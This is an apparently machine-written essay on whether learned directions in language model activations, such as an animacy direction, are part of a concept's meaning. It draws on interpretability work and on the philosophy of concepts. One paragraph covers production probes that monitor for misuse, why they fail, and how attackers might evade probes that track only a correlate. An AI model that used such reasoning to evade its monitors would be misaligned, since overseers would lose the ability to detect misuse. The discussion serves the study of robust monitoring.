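# What makes a learned direction part of a concept's meaning in language models

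## Directions, probes and concepts: what is being asked

A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers and uses them to predict the next word. Interpretability researchers study those numbers to explain what the model does. Many look for directions, which are lines through the space of possible number lists along which the model's internal state shifts when the text concerns one sort of thing rather than another. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists reported directions for the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude of places, political leaning and truthfulness, among others. Animacy is the distinction between living, sentient or intentionally acting things and everything else, and it is a convenient case to study.

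Suppose a researcher runs a few thousand sentences through a model, records the numbers it computes at each noun, and fits a simple classifier that separates animate nouns such as "dog" and "teacher" from inanimate ones such as "hammer" and "storm". If the classifier sorts new nouns almost without error, something in the model varies with animacy. This doesn't settle whether the direction the classifier found is even part of the model's concept of an animate thing. A barometer's reading also distinguishes stormy days from calm ones, but it isn't part of the storm. The question is what evidence would show that the direction is part of the concept rather than only correlated with it.

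### Activations and the two simplest estimators

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vectors in turn, mixing in information from the surrounding text. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts such as ambition and envy in Llama-3-8B, a small open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Their classifiers did little better than chance on the vectors that enter the first layer, since those carry only the identity of a single token, but did well above chance at every later layer. Animacy can sometimes be identified from the token alone, as with "teacher", but a word like "mouse" can mean an animal or a computer device depending on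 the sentence.

A direction is a unit vector $w$ in the space of activations. The projection of an activation $h$ on it gives a score:

$$s(h) = w^\top h = \sum_i w_i h_i$$

The score is a single number, so two activations with the same score can differ in any direction perpendicular to $w$. In Llama-3-8B, these directions span 4,095 dimensions.

The simplest way to find $w$ is to average the activations of the animate nouns, average those of the inanimate nouns, and take the difference, scaled to length one:

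$$w = \frac{\mu^+ - \mu^-}{\lVert \mu^+ - \mu^- \rVert}$$

The other common way is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from activations. A logistic probe turns a weighted sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{animate} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and the offset $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, $-\sum_i \left[ y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \right]$, where $y_i$ is 1 for an animate noun and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the probability that the probe assigns to "animate". The loss is largest for confident mistakes. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) fits both estimators to the same activations, from 243 positive and 243 neutral examples per concept. It scales the probe's weights to unit length so that they also define a direction.

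The difference of class means and a logistic probe can give different directions. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why for truth in *The Geometry of Truth*, and the same explanation applies to animacy. In an idealised case, a model encodes animacy along a unit direction $u$ and the size of things along another, $v$, at 60° to $u$, and the nouns in both classes vary widely in size around the same average. Size then cancels out of the difference of means, which points along $u$. Variation in size only adds error to a logistic probe's score, so training moves the probe towards a direction perpendicular to $v$, which is 30° away from $u$. The probe therefore sorts the nouns better than the difference of means does, although it is a worse guide to where the model encodes animacy. If the animate nouns name smaller things on average than the inanimate ones, the difference of means is also wrong,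 because it includes a difference in size.

### Three versions of the linear representation hypothesis

Both estimators rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) found that this name covers three different claims.

In the subspace version, changing a concept's value always moves the vector in the same direction, so "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man". In the measurement version, a linear probe can predict the concept's value, so the log odds of the output being French, for example, are a linear function of the activation. In the intervention version, adding a suitable vector changes the value of one concept and no other, so the output switches from English to French but a text about a woman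 remains about a woman.

Park and colleagues proved that the versions are connected. In their setup, the model gives the context a vector $\lambda$ and each possible next word $y$ a vector $\gamma(y)$, and the probability of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda^\top \gamma(y))$. The subspace version leads to the measurement version because the log odds of "queen" against "king" equal $\lambda^\top(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king}))$, which is, up to scale, the projection of $\lambda$ onto the gender direction. A parallel result links directions among context vectors to intervention, and a specially chosen inner product (the rule that fixes lengths and angles) maps directions among word vectors to directions among context vectors.

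These proofs concern only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues stress, whereas probing and steering experiments usually work best in the middle layers. A successful probe at layer 15 therefore doesn't guarantee that adding the same vector will change the output as intended. The pairs are also a problem, because although "king" has a partner that differs only in gender, no English word means what "hammer" means with only the animacy changed. Lee and colleagues propose that anyone claiming linear representation should name the model, layer, feature and set of inputs, and should state whether the claim is about how a representation forms or how it is used.

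### Correlated, used, constitutive

That last requirement separates two of the three claims one could make about the animacy direction. The direction is merely correlated with the concept if it varies with the concept in the tested examples but could change or vanish and leave the concept intact. It is causally used if altering it changes the model's behaviour on some task in the expected way. It is constitutive if the model would not have the concept without that direction or something that plays its role.

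A probe can pick up properties that are merely correlated with the concept it is meant to detect. Park and colleagues observe that if the French texts in a sample were mostly about men, a probe for French could also pick up maleness. An animacy probe could likewise rely on something that goes with animate nouns, such as being the subject of "said". Even when a probe recovers the right information, the model may not use it. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports evidence of this kind for sentences such as "Mary promised John to leave", where Mary, not the nearer noun John, is the one leaving. A linear probe recovered more of the correct structure from the activations than the models' answers reflected, and the gap remained in a model with 14 billion parameters.

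To show that a model uses the information in its activations, a researcher has to intervene on them. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes a counterfactual test in which the researcher reduces the information an activation carries about a property, leaves the activation otherwise unchanged, and checks whether performance on the task gets worse. Her other two criteria for representation are that the activations carry the information and that they could in principle misrepresent the property.

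Marks and Tegmark intervened in the opposite way, by adding information. They shifted the activations of false statements along a candidate truth direction and measured how far the model's answers moved towards "TRUE". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means as much confidence in "TRUE" as for true statements. Among directions learned from data about cities, the difference of means scored 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B and the logistic direction 0.13, although the two classified the test statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, their scores were nearly equal (0.58 and 0.55).

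As a control, Marks and Tegmark computed another difference of means from text that had nothing to do with facts, where the last word was simply likely or unlikely. Probes from this data were worse than chance at telling true from false on some of the test sets. Yet adding the direction to false statements in the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.70, not far behind the direction from the cities data. Marks and Tegmark suspect that this is because truth and probability were almost perfectly correlated in the statements they used for the intervention. If they are right, adding this direction can change whether the model labels a statement true, but it is hard to believe that the concept of truth consists in it.

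Much of the interpretability literature tests only whether a model uses a feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that raising or suppressing a feature should influence the behaviour associated with a concept. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) grant that an internal state can respond more strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge than to anything else without representing the bridge. They then rely heavily on an experiment in which Anthropic researchers forced such a state in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum, and the model said it was the bridge. The experiment shows that the state has a causal role, but leaves open whether the model's ability to say where the bridge is, or what it is for, depends on that state.

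Animacy illustrates the difference. If deleting the direction makes a model write "the teacher which" instead of "the teacher who", but the model still answers that teachers breathe and hammers do not, then it used the direction to choose pronouns and kept the concept without it. If the model can also no longer sort new nouns by animacy or infer "it can be hungry" from "it is an animal", that is much better evidence that the direction is part of the concept. It is still not proof, because deleting the model's first layer would destroy all of those abilities too, and nobody counts the first layer as part of the concept. Distinguishing part of a concept from a precondition for it requires a view of what concepts are.

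Two proposals already require more than use on a single task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria lose generality because they tie each verdict to one task. That loss is serious for concepts, which are used in many tasks. For beliefs, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) adds coherence and uniformity to accuracy and use. Roughly, coherence means that the state respects logical relations, and uniformity means that it works the same way across subject matters.

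Each of the three claims asserts more than the one before, but a later claim can hold without an earlier one. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone and Ettorre, 2026) compared the direction that best detects a behaviour with the one that best causes it. A single direction did both for output format (clean JSON, a data format, versus JSON inside markdown code marks). In other cases the two directions differed, so a vector can be good at causing a behaviour but poor at detecting it.

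### Vehicle, content and two questions with one wording

"Is the animacy direction part of the concept's meaning?" can be read in two ways, which philosophers of mind help to separate by distinguishing a representation's vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. Harding suggests that the natural vehicle in a neural network is the pattern of activations across inputs. Interpretability researchers often blur vehicle and content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that "feature" sometimes means a component of the model, such as a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Even when "feature" refers to a vehicle, its use is loose. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes it being applied to neurons,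 directions and parts of circuits.

Finding a direction does not settle what it represents. Lee and colleagues retell an example from a model of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to classify discs as black or white reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes on the same model trained to classify them as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99 per cent. "Animate" can also be interpreted in different ways. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses only nouns for persons as its animate targets, because it contrasts intentional agents with inanimate causes. There would be no particular reason to expect a direction representing that contrast to group "dog" with "teacher".

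On one reading, the question is whether the model's concept ANIMATE (capitals mark concepts) consists in a direction that encodes it. Strictly, a vector is not part of a meaning, just as ink is not part of a written word's meaning. The defensible claim is that the direction is a vehicle that carries the concept, and that its role in the model's computations helps determine which concept it carries. The role matters more than the particular vector. Park and colleagues point out that one can transform all of a model's context vectors, and compensate in the word vectors, without changing any output probability. Every direction changes, but it would be odd to say that the model had lost its concepts.

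On the other reading, the question is whether ANIMATE is itself part of a richer concept such as CAT, or only something the model has learned about cats, like their being pets. A high animacy score for "cat" is consistent with both answers, and philosophers have long disputed whether cats would still be cats if they turned out to be robots. The answer to the question about the vehicle can be yes even if the answer to the question about CAT is no, and an experiment designed to answer one will often not answer the other.

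### Why monitoring and editing depend on the answer

Companies already run probes on models in public use. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) describes a shift from using probes for analysis to using them in production to monitor for misuse. They are attractive because they need little extra computation, since the model already computes the activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose work informed the probes now running in Gemini, found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. A probe that detects only a correlate of misuse is good enough for a monitor until inputs change or someone searches for inputs that break the correlation. Evading the probe would be harder if the model could not process a request as an attack without the state that the probe detects, because avoiding that state would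 also make the model less competent at the attacker's task.

Replacing a model raises the same issue. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) states that reusing an old probe assumes the successor preserves the representation closely enough for the old classifier to work. If the probe detects only a correlate of the concept, training could remove that correlate and leave the concept unchanged.

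Editing depends on the answer even more directly. An engineer who deletes only a correlate of a concept leaves the concept itself intact, and may not notice because the probe no longer detects it. Galeone and Ettorre had to rotate a detection direction by 15° towards the controlling one to get refusals in 73 and 60 per cent of cases on two new categories of entity, a result they call a partial bridge. It also matters for editing whether ANIMATE is part of CAT. If it is, even a precise edit that removes ANIMATE will damage CAT. Otherwise, any damage to CAT is a side effect that a better edit could avoid.

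To judge a constitutive claim, a researcher first needs a standard from the philosophy of concepts for what could count as part of a concept. The researcher then decides what the direction is supposed to represent, since living things, sentient things and agents are different classes. That decision determines which examples and controls to use, so it should come before fitting a direction. The direction's geometry can suggest how categories relate, and interventions such as steering and ablation test whether the model uses the direction. The last and most demanding test is whether the inferences that belong to the concept depend on the direction.

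## Deciding whether any feature is part of a concept

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what makes a concept the concept it is, and what counts as evidence that a direction is part of a concept depends on who is right. Suppose a model computes a high animacy score whenever it processes "cat". On one theory, animacy is part of the concept CAT only if nothing inanimate could be a cat. On another, animacy is part of CAT if it makes something a better example of a cat. According to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, CAT has no parts, so no feature in the activations could be part of it.

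### Definitions, prototypes and regions of a space

The oldest theory identifies a concept with a definition, a list of conditions that every member meets and that nothing else meets in full. BACHELOR consists of UNMARRIED and MAN, so a married man is not a bachelor. If the definition of CAT includes ANIMAL, then ANIMATE is part of CAT too. On this theory, an animacy direction would be constitutive of CAT if a low score on it always ruled an item out. Something with fur, whiskers and a miaow but no animacy would not count as a cat, no matter how many other catlike features it had.

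Few everyday words have definitions that survive scrutiny. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch added another reason for doubt. People rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, and they are quicker to confirm that it is one, which is puzzling if both simply meet the definition. Prototype theories explain this by identifying a concept with a weighted summary of typical features. An item $x$ falls under the concept if

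$$\sum_i a_i f_i(x) > \theta$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the degree to which $x$ has feature $i$, $a_i$ is the weight of that feature and $\theta$ is a threshold. No single feature is essential. A direction is constitutive if it supplies one of the weighted features, so raising the score should make an item more typical, but enough other features should be able to outweigh a low score. The definitional theory predicts the opposite, and a researcher could test the two against each other with descriptions of things that are catlike in every way except animacy.

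A linear probe also adds up weighted numbers and compares the total with a threshold, so fitting one imposes the form of a prototype on the activations. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the model uses a prototype. Typicality can also wrongly suggest a prototype. People rate some even numbers as better examples than others, although they know the definition and apply it without exception.

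Peter Gärdenfors's *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) represents concepts geometrically instead of as lists of features. The dimensions are qualities such as hue, brightness and size, and points that are closer together represent more similar things. A natural property is a convex region, meaning that every point between two points in the region is also in it. A concept like CAT combines regions from several groups of dimensions, such as shape, size and behaviour. An animacy direction would be part of CAT's meaning if it were one of the dimensions on which CAT occupies a region.

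This vocabulary is so close to that of interpretability that it is easy to claim support for the theory too soon. The activations that a linear probe labels "animate" always form a convex region. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ both score above the threshold, so does any mixture of them, because for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1

$$w^\top(\lambda h_1 + (1-\lambda)h_2) + b = \lambda\,(w^\top h_1 + b) + (1-\lambda)(w^\top h_2 + b) > 0$$

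The same would be true of a probe fitted to random labels. Evidence about similarity would be better. If animacy is a dimension of the model's space, moving a noun along that dimension should change which other nouns the model treats as most similar to it.

### Roles and atoms

Conceptual role theories, which Ned Block championed in the 1980s, identify a concept by what leads a thinker to apply it and what the thinker concludes from it. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, borrow Block's illustration from physics. The equation $f = ma$ states how force, mass and acceleration are related, but it is not exactly a definition of any of them. Most people who use it could say little about what mass ultimately is, yet their thoughts about force still have meaning. Similarly, ANIMATE would be the concept that a thinker applies to dogs and teachers and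 uses to conclude that a thing can be hungry or frightened.

Inferences can depend on a direction, although a direction is not itself an inference. A direction would be constitutive of the concept ANIMATE if altering it disrupted both the inferences that something is animate and the inferences drawn from that. Suppose that after an intervention a model no longer classifies a teacher as alive, but still outputs "it can be hungry" when a text explicitly states that something is alive. The intervention has disrupted one way of applying the concept but not the inferences that follow from it, so the altered direction does not meet this condition.

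Christopher Peacocke's version, in *A Study of Concepts* (1992), is narrower. He gives each concept a possession condition, which states what a thinker must be disposed to do to have it. For AND, the thinker must find it compelling, without further argument, to infer "$p$ and $q$" from $p$ and $q$, and to infer either part from "$p$ and $q$". The thinker's other beliefs don't matter. With a possession condition for ANIMATE, a researcher would know exactly which inferences to test, but none is generally accepted. A condition that included hunger, for instance, would leave out ghosts, which many stories treat as animate.

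Fodor rejected all these theories. He held that simple concepts, roughly those that single words express, have no internal structure. He also held that CAT is about cats because of a lawful connection between cats and the mental symbol CAT. Someone could therefore have CAT while believing that cats are machines, or while having no concept of an animal. On this view ANIMATE is never part of CAT, though it is part of a complex concept such as ANIMATE TOY.

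Even if Fodor is right, a direction could still be the vehicle of ANIMATE. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) say that matching contents to brain states would require the same constituent state to occur in the thought that something is red, in the decision to paint the cat red, and in the thought that red is as far from green as blue is from yellow. They knew of no case that met this condition. The corresponding test in a language model is whether a direction fitted on plain assertions such as "the dog is alive" also occurs in "the statue is not alive" and "if the stone were alive".

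### If cats turned out to be robots

In "It Ain't Necessarily So" (1962), Hilary Putnam tested the definitional theory with a thought experiment. Suppose scientists discover that all cats have always been robots controlled from Mars. Either "cats are animals" is false, or there have never been any cats. Putnam chose the first answer, arguing that people would go on calling these things cats and would be right to. If so, being an animal isn't part of the meaning of "cat", because a discovery could show that cats aren't animals. Saul Kripke similarly argued that if gold proved not to be a metal, people would not conclude that gold doesn't exist.

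Jerrold Katz defended the opposite answer. In his view, "cat" means a feline animal, so a robot can't be a cat, and the discovery would show that there are no cats. Katz could still explain how people would talk about the robots. A speaker can pick out a guest as "the man drinking champagne" even if the glass contains water, as long as the listeners share the mistake. Speakers who say "that cat" would pick out a robot in the same way, even though the word would not literally apply to it.

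The philosopher John Canfield thought that if tigers proved to be quite different from what everyone believed, we could say either that tigers are not what we thought or that the man-eaters of the jungle that Blake wrote about never existed. The choice depends on whether "tiger" stands for the particular things people have been pointing at or for things with the properties they believed tigers to have.

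In *Essentialism, word use, and concepts*, Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996) tested whether ordinary speakers share Putnam's intuition. They gave 28 students stories about seven kinds: cat, tiger, water, gold, bronze, lemon and oak. In one story, the reader has a pet cat called Tibby and learns that all cats, including Tibby, are robots controlled from Mars. In another, only Tibby is a robot. The students judged pairs of statements true or false, such as "Tibby is a cat, though we were wrong about her being a mammal" and a counterpart in which Tibby is not a cat. A second experiment, with 37 students, presented the stories in random order.

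For the story in which the whole kind proves to be different, Putnam's view predicts "true" for the positive statement and "false" for the negative one. The students gave this pair of answers 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 76 per cent in the second, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. They contradicted themselves, by accepting both statements or rejecting both, 31 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 15 per cent in the second. The remaining 11 and 9 per cent of responses were the reverse pair, which Katz's view predicts.

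Braisby and colleagues conclude that people do not use these words as Putnam's theory requires. That conclusion is fair if, as they argue, the theory allows no exceptions. But Putnam's answer was far more common than Katz's. The students accepted the positive statement on its own 87 and 90 per cent of the time, and the joint figure is lower mainly because they often accepted the negative statement too. These percentages pool all seven kinds, so they don't give a rate for cats alone.

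In the story about a single robot, Putnam and Katz would agree that if cats in general are mammals and Tibby is a robot, then Tibby is not a cat. But the students gave the predicted pair of answers only 46 and 47 per cent of the time, and about half the time they accepted that she was a cat. A prototype theory could accommodate this, since Tibby still has most of the typical features of a cat.

Braisby and colleagues explain the contradictions by supposing that a word like "cat" has more than one sense, one tied to the things themselves and another to the properties people associate with them. Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2017) similarly argue that people apply two sets of criteria when they categorise natural kinds. If that is right, animacy could be part of CAT in one sense and not in the other. A researcher who asks a model only whether a robot cat is a cat won't know which sense the answer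 reflects.

Asking people about their concepts does not reliably settle the matter either. In the second experiment, 27 of the 37 students said nobody could consistently give the same answer to both membership statements. Those 27 contradicted themselves about as often as the ten who thought it was possible. A language model's statement that cats are necessarily animals is not obviously more trustworthy, because its classifications may depend on something else.

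### Meaning, belief and the edited model

Putnam and Katz disagree about where the meaning of "cat" ends and beliefs about cats begin. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), W. V. Quine argued that there is no such boundary. Philosophers had called a sentence analytic if it is true by virtue of meaning alone, like "bachelors are unmarried", and synthetic if its truth also depends on the world, like "bachelors live longer than they used to". Quine objected that every explanation of analyticity is circular. Analyticity is explained by sameness of meaning, and two words are said to have the same meaning if swapping them in sentences beginning "necessarily" never changes whether those sentences are true. But "necessarily" here just means that what follows is analytic.

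He also argued that experience never tests a sentence on its own. A surprising result shows that something scientists believe is wrong, but they have more than one way to correct it, and no sentence is immune to revision. If this is correct, being an animal is no more part of the meaning of "cat" than anything else people firmly believe about cats.

The word "constitutive" doesn't separate important directions from trivial ones if every inference about cats helps determine the concept CAT, or if none does. On the first view, which is holism, any direction that affects any such inference is constitutive, including one that carries only the information that cats are popular on the internet. On the second view, supporting an inference never makes a direction constitutive.

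Holism also makes the experiment hard to interpret, because testing a constitutive claim requires comparing the original model with an edited one that draws somewhat different inferences. Fodor and Lepore describe the same problem for people. Suppose one person believes that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. They presumably share the concept NEBRASKA, but if beliefs help to fix concepts, we need a principle for deciding how much their beliefs can differ before their concepts differ too. Without such a principle, the edited model's mistakes about animals could mean either that it has lost the concept or that it has the same concept and false beliefs.

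H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied to Quine in 1956 that people who have never met agree about which new examples are analytic, so the distinction must correspond to a real difference. For example, you would find it hard to believe that a three-year-old understands an advanced theory in logic, but if someone told you that a three-year-old is an adult, you wouldn't know what they were claiming. Quine's defenders can accept that people agree but explain it differently, perhaps by saying that some beliefs are so entrenched that people can't easily imagine giving them up.

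Putnam allowed that "bachelor" has something like a definition, because being an unmarried man is the only test anyone uses for applying it. A word such as "energy" appears in many laws, and physicists could abandon any one of them without changing the subject. "Animate" seems closer to "energy", since people recognise animate things by movement, breathing, speech and apparent purpose, none of which is decisive. Peacocke's possession conditions are another reply, since they make a few inferences necessary for having the concept and treat the rest as beliefs. It is hard to justify this selection without assuming the analytic-synthetic distinction that Quine rejected.

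The reply that suits experiments best is to make centrality a matter of degree. In 1998 the psychologists Steven Sloman, Bradley Love and Woo-kyoung Ahn proposed that a feature is central to a concept to the extent that the concept's other features depend on it. In its simplest form, the centrality of feature $i$ is

$$c_i = \sum_{j \neq i} d_{ij}$$

where $d_{ij}$ measures how strongly feature $j$ depends on feature $i$. Their full version repeats the calculation, so that supporting a central feature counts for more than supporting a peripheral one.

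For a language model, one could estimate $d_{ij}$ by removing feature $i$ and recording how much the probability of feature $j$ falls. Suppose removing animacy from the activations for "cat" lowers the probability of "gets hungry" by 0.6, of "can be frightened" by 0.7 and of "has whiskers" by 0.1. The centrality of animacy is the sum of these drops, 1.4. If removing "has whiskers" lowers the probabilities of the other three features by a total of 0.1, animacy is much more central to the model's concept than whiskers are.

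The number depends on which features the researcher lists, and the theory sets no threshold for it. It is also high for mere preconditions, such as the model's first layer. A researcher can correct for this by measuring the damage to unrelated concepts, such as TRIANGLE, and counting only the damage to the target concept that exceeds it. With that control, "constitutive" can mean "far more central than the alternatives on a stated list". This is a weaker sense than Katz's, but Quine's arguments do not apply to it.

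Fodor and Lepore would object that a graded notion can't replace a strict one. Things are always similar in some respect, and which respect can matter. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is much like being dead, but a good theory of the word "dead" wouldn't treat the two as interchangeable. They also argue that similarity isn't preserved when words combine. "Cat" is similar in meaning to part of "the leopard is on the mat", and leopards resemble explosions in being dangerous, but "cat" has nothing to do with "the explosion caused a lot of damage". These are serious objections to a theory that explains all of meaning by similarity, but they matter less to a researcher who only wants to rank directions within one concept.

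### What makes a dimension a dimension of animacy

The philosophical dispute closest to this question began with neural networks much smaller than today's language models. In *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989), Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a region in a network's activation space, and that concepts are similar if their regions are close together. He later illustrated the idea with faces. Each face has a position in a space whose dimensions correspond to properties such as nose width, and he guessed that the human version of this space has at least twenty dimensions. On this account, a network that places CAT high on an animacy dimension represents cats as highly animate.

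Fodor and Lepore asked what determines the dimensions. One could describe apples by their place in a space of colours, or red by its place in a space of fruits, and the geometry gives no reason to prefer the first description. The same problem also arises in work on language models. Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and the number of directions researchers get from the same model depends on the settings they choose. Williams and colleagues suggest that there may be no single correct set, and that different sets may suit different purposes, such as control or detecting deception. If they are right, a claim that animacy is one of a model's basic dimensions is incomplete without a stated purpose.

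Fodor and Lepore's next objection is harder to answer. Anyone who places CAT on an animacy dimension is in effect claiming that the inference from "cat" to "animate" is part of what makes CAT the concept it is. But the dimension must itself represent animacy, and explaining that by its relation to CAT would be circular. Churchland answered that causal connections to the world give the dimensions their content. Fodor and Lepore replied that if a causal connection to animate things is enough for ANIMATE, a causal connection to cats should be enough for CAT, and then CAT doesn't need a position in a space.

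Fodor and Lepore also asked how two minds with different dimensions could share a concept. In their example, one person's space has only three dimensions: hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. Another person's space adds an animacy dimension, and this person thinks that rocks are more animate than turtles. The two people agree about rocks on every dimension they share, but Fodor and Lepore doubt that the two have similar concepts of a rock. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* discusses a related difficulty, which arises because two people can learn about the same things through quite different histories.

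### How far similarity of structure goes

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, whose work a longer paper of 2000 developed, answered that nobody needs to match the dimensions. If relations between points determine what the points represent, it is enough to compare those relations. Their method is to present the same $m$ inputs to two networks and record the activations $x_1, \dots, x_m$ in one network and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ in the other. For every pair of inputs one then computes the distances

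$$d^X_{ij} = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert, \qquad d^Y_{ij} = \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert$$

This gives two lists of $m(m-1)/2$ distances, and the correlation between the lists measures how similar the structures are. The networks can have different numbers of units, and rotating, shifting or uniformly stretching one of the spaces doesn't change the result.

They tested the method on small networks that sorted measurements of light from 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Different ways of encoding the measurements stood in for different sense organs. When networks had the same encoding but different random starting weights, the correlations were all above 0.87. Networks with three different encodings still correlated above 0.8. In a second experiment, networks with three to ten units in the middle layer had an average correlation of 0.934 with one another when they shared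 an encoding.

These results show that networks of different sizes can share a structure and that one can measure how much they share. Laakso and Cottrell regard this as the criterion that Fodor and Lepore demanded. But the evidence across encodings is weaker than it looks, because the three encodings that produced the high correlations were already similar to one another as inputs, with correlations between about 0.6 and nearly 1. A fourth encoding, which numbered the samples in order, was almost uncorrelated with the rest. Networks trained on it had somewhat lower correlations with the others in the first experiment, and correlations of only about 0.3 in the second. Laakso and Cottrell suspect that the further drop came from less training. Still, this encoding was the hardest test of their claim about different senses, and it gave the weakest results in both experiments.

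Fodor and Lepore objected, in response to Churchland's use of this work, that it compares the wrong spaces. The dimensions of a neural space are the activity levels of neurons, whereas the dimensions of a semantic space are properties such as animacy. Matching brain states across brains of different sizes therefore doesn't establish that their contents match. They also argued that a state's function can change when the network around it grows. If a pattern of activity in a few neurons makes an animal with a small brain flee, the same neurons in a larger brain may do something else or nothing. This is a good objection to assuming that a direction keeps its meaning from one model to its successor, but it doesn't rule out showing by experiment that a particular direction does.

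The measure has a more specific weakness for anyone interested in one direction. Suppose a researcher removes the animacy direction $w$ from every activation, so that $h$ becomes $h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w$. The new distances are given by

$$\lVert h'_i - h'_j \rVert^2 = \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2 - \left(w^\top (h_i - h_j)\right)^2$$

If the difference in animacy makes up 2 per cent of the squared distance between "dog" and "hammer", removing it shortens that distance by only about 1 per cent. The distance between "dog" and "teacher" hardly changes. Across thousands of pairs that differ in many other ways, the correlation between the old and new distances would stay very close to 1. The two models would therefore score as nearly identical on this measure even if the edited one could no longer distinguish animals from tools.

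Similar geometry can also mislead in ordinary comparisons. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that representational similarity analysis, which researchers in neuroscience and AI use to compare systems in much the same way, can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism. Townsend (2023) extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to evaluate structural theories of representation, which are based on a correspondence between the relations inside a network and the organisation of what it represents. Such a correspondence would be more informative than a match between two networks, since two networks could share the same mistake.

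Laakso and Cottrell therefore refute the claim that spaces with different dimensions can never be compared. They do not show what makes a dimension represent animacy, or whether losing that dimension would mean losing the concept. Their networks had all learned the same five colour labels, and the method requires knowing which input produced each point. Two language models trained on similar text would probably have similar geometries whether or not either used animacy.

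### Conceptual role in language models

Piantadosi and Hill have made the best-known case for applying conceptual role semantics to language models. Their main example is the postage stamp. A stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online, and nobody has considered all the possibilities, so the word can't get its meaning from a set of known examples. Roughly, people call something a stamp if someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, a model that has learned these connections between stamps, payment, letters and delivery has acquired part of the concept.

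One therefore has to discover what a model's internal states mean by examining how they relate to each other, not by inspecting the model's training data, architecture or training objective. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that models trained only on text recover much of the geometry of colour, and that larger models match human judgements more closely. They also cite models' success at tasks that require the right relations between concepts, such as answering factual questions and resolving ambiguous pronouns.

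Piantadosi and Hill's evidence falls short of their own standard. Success at a task shows that some internal states have suitable relations, but not which states. Geometry shows that certain states are near each other, but not that one leads to another. They compare concepts to the logical symbol AND, which means conjunction only if it interacts in the right way with TRUE and FALSE. The position of AND in a space wouldn't establish that it does, and similarly, the position of "cat" on an animacy direction doesn't establish that the model infers anything from that position.

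Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that text alone can't provide meaning, because it doesn't connect words to things. They imagined an octopus that learns to imitate two people's messages by eavesdropping on them. It could use the word "coconut" fluently and still be unable to find a coconut. Piantadosi and Hill reply that many meaningful expressions refer to nothing, such as "aphid-sized accordion", and that reference is only one optional part of a concept's role. Their reply is persuasive for expressions like that one, but less so for natural kinds, because they accept that reference is relevant to some concepts. They cite Putnam, who argued that the things themselves help to fix the meaning of words like "cat" and "water".

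Piantadosi and Hill accept the holist consequence that if "payment" changes its meaning, "postage stamp" does too. They also treat learning as gradual enrichment. When people discovered that water is H₂O, their concept of water gained new connections, but it was already meaningful. An animacy direction could enrich a model's concept of a cat in the same way without being essential to it. Piantadosi and Hill don't say which connections a concept could lose and still be the same concept, which we would need to know to claim that a direction is constitutive of it.

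Another group of philosophers applies a version of conceptual role theory in which the roles are social. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) draw on Robert Brandom, who holds that a sentence's meaning depends on the norms speakers hold each other to about what entitles someone to assert it and what else asserting it commits them to. They interpret training on human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers shape the model, as one source of such norms. Vladimír Havlík and Emma Borg had already suggested that inferential theories suit language models. Havlík (2023) defends machine understanding in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, where he argues that even a mechanical rule-follower must identify a symbol and its position, and counts this as minimal semantic content. This content is very limited, because a program can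 identify the letters of "cat" without being able to conclude anything about cats.

Arai and Tsugawa reject the rival view that meaning consists in truth conditions partly because it would imply that models produce text without meaning, which they find counterintuitive. Bender and Koller would accept that implication, so the argument won't persuade them. Arai and Tsugawa also acknowledge tensions between Brandom's theory and language models, which don't compute by manipulating sentences according to rules. If Brandom is right that norms among speakers fix the meaning of "animate", no direction in a model's activations is part of that meaning. A direction could at most help the model conform to those norms.

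### The evidence that each theory would require

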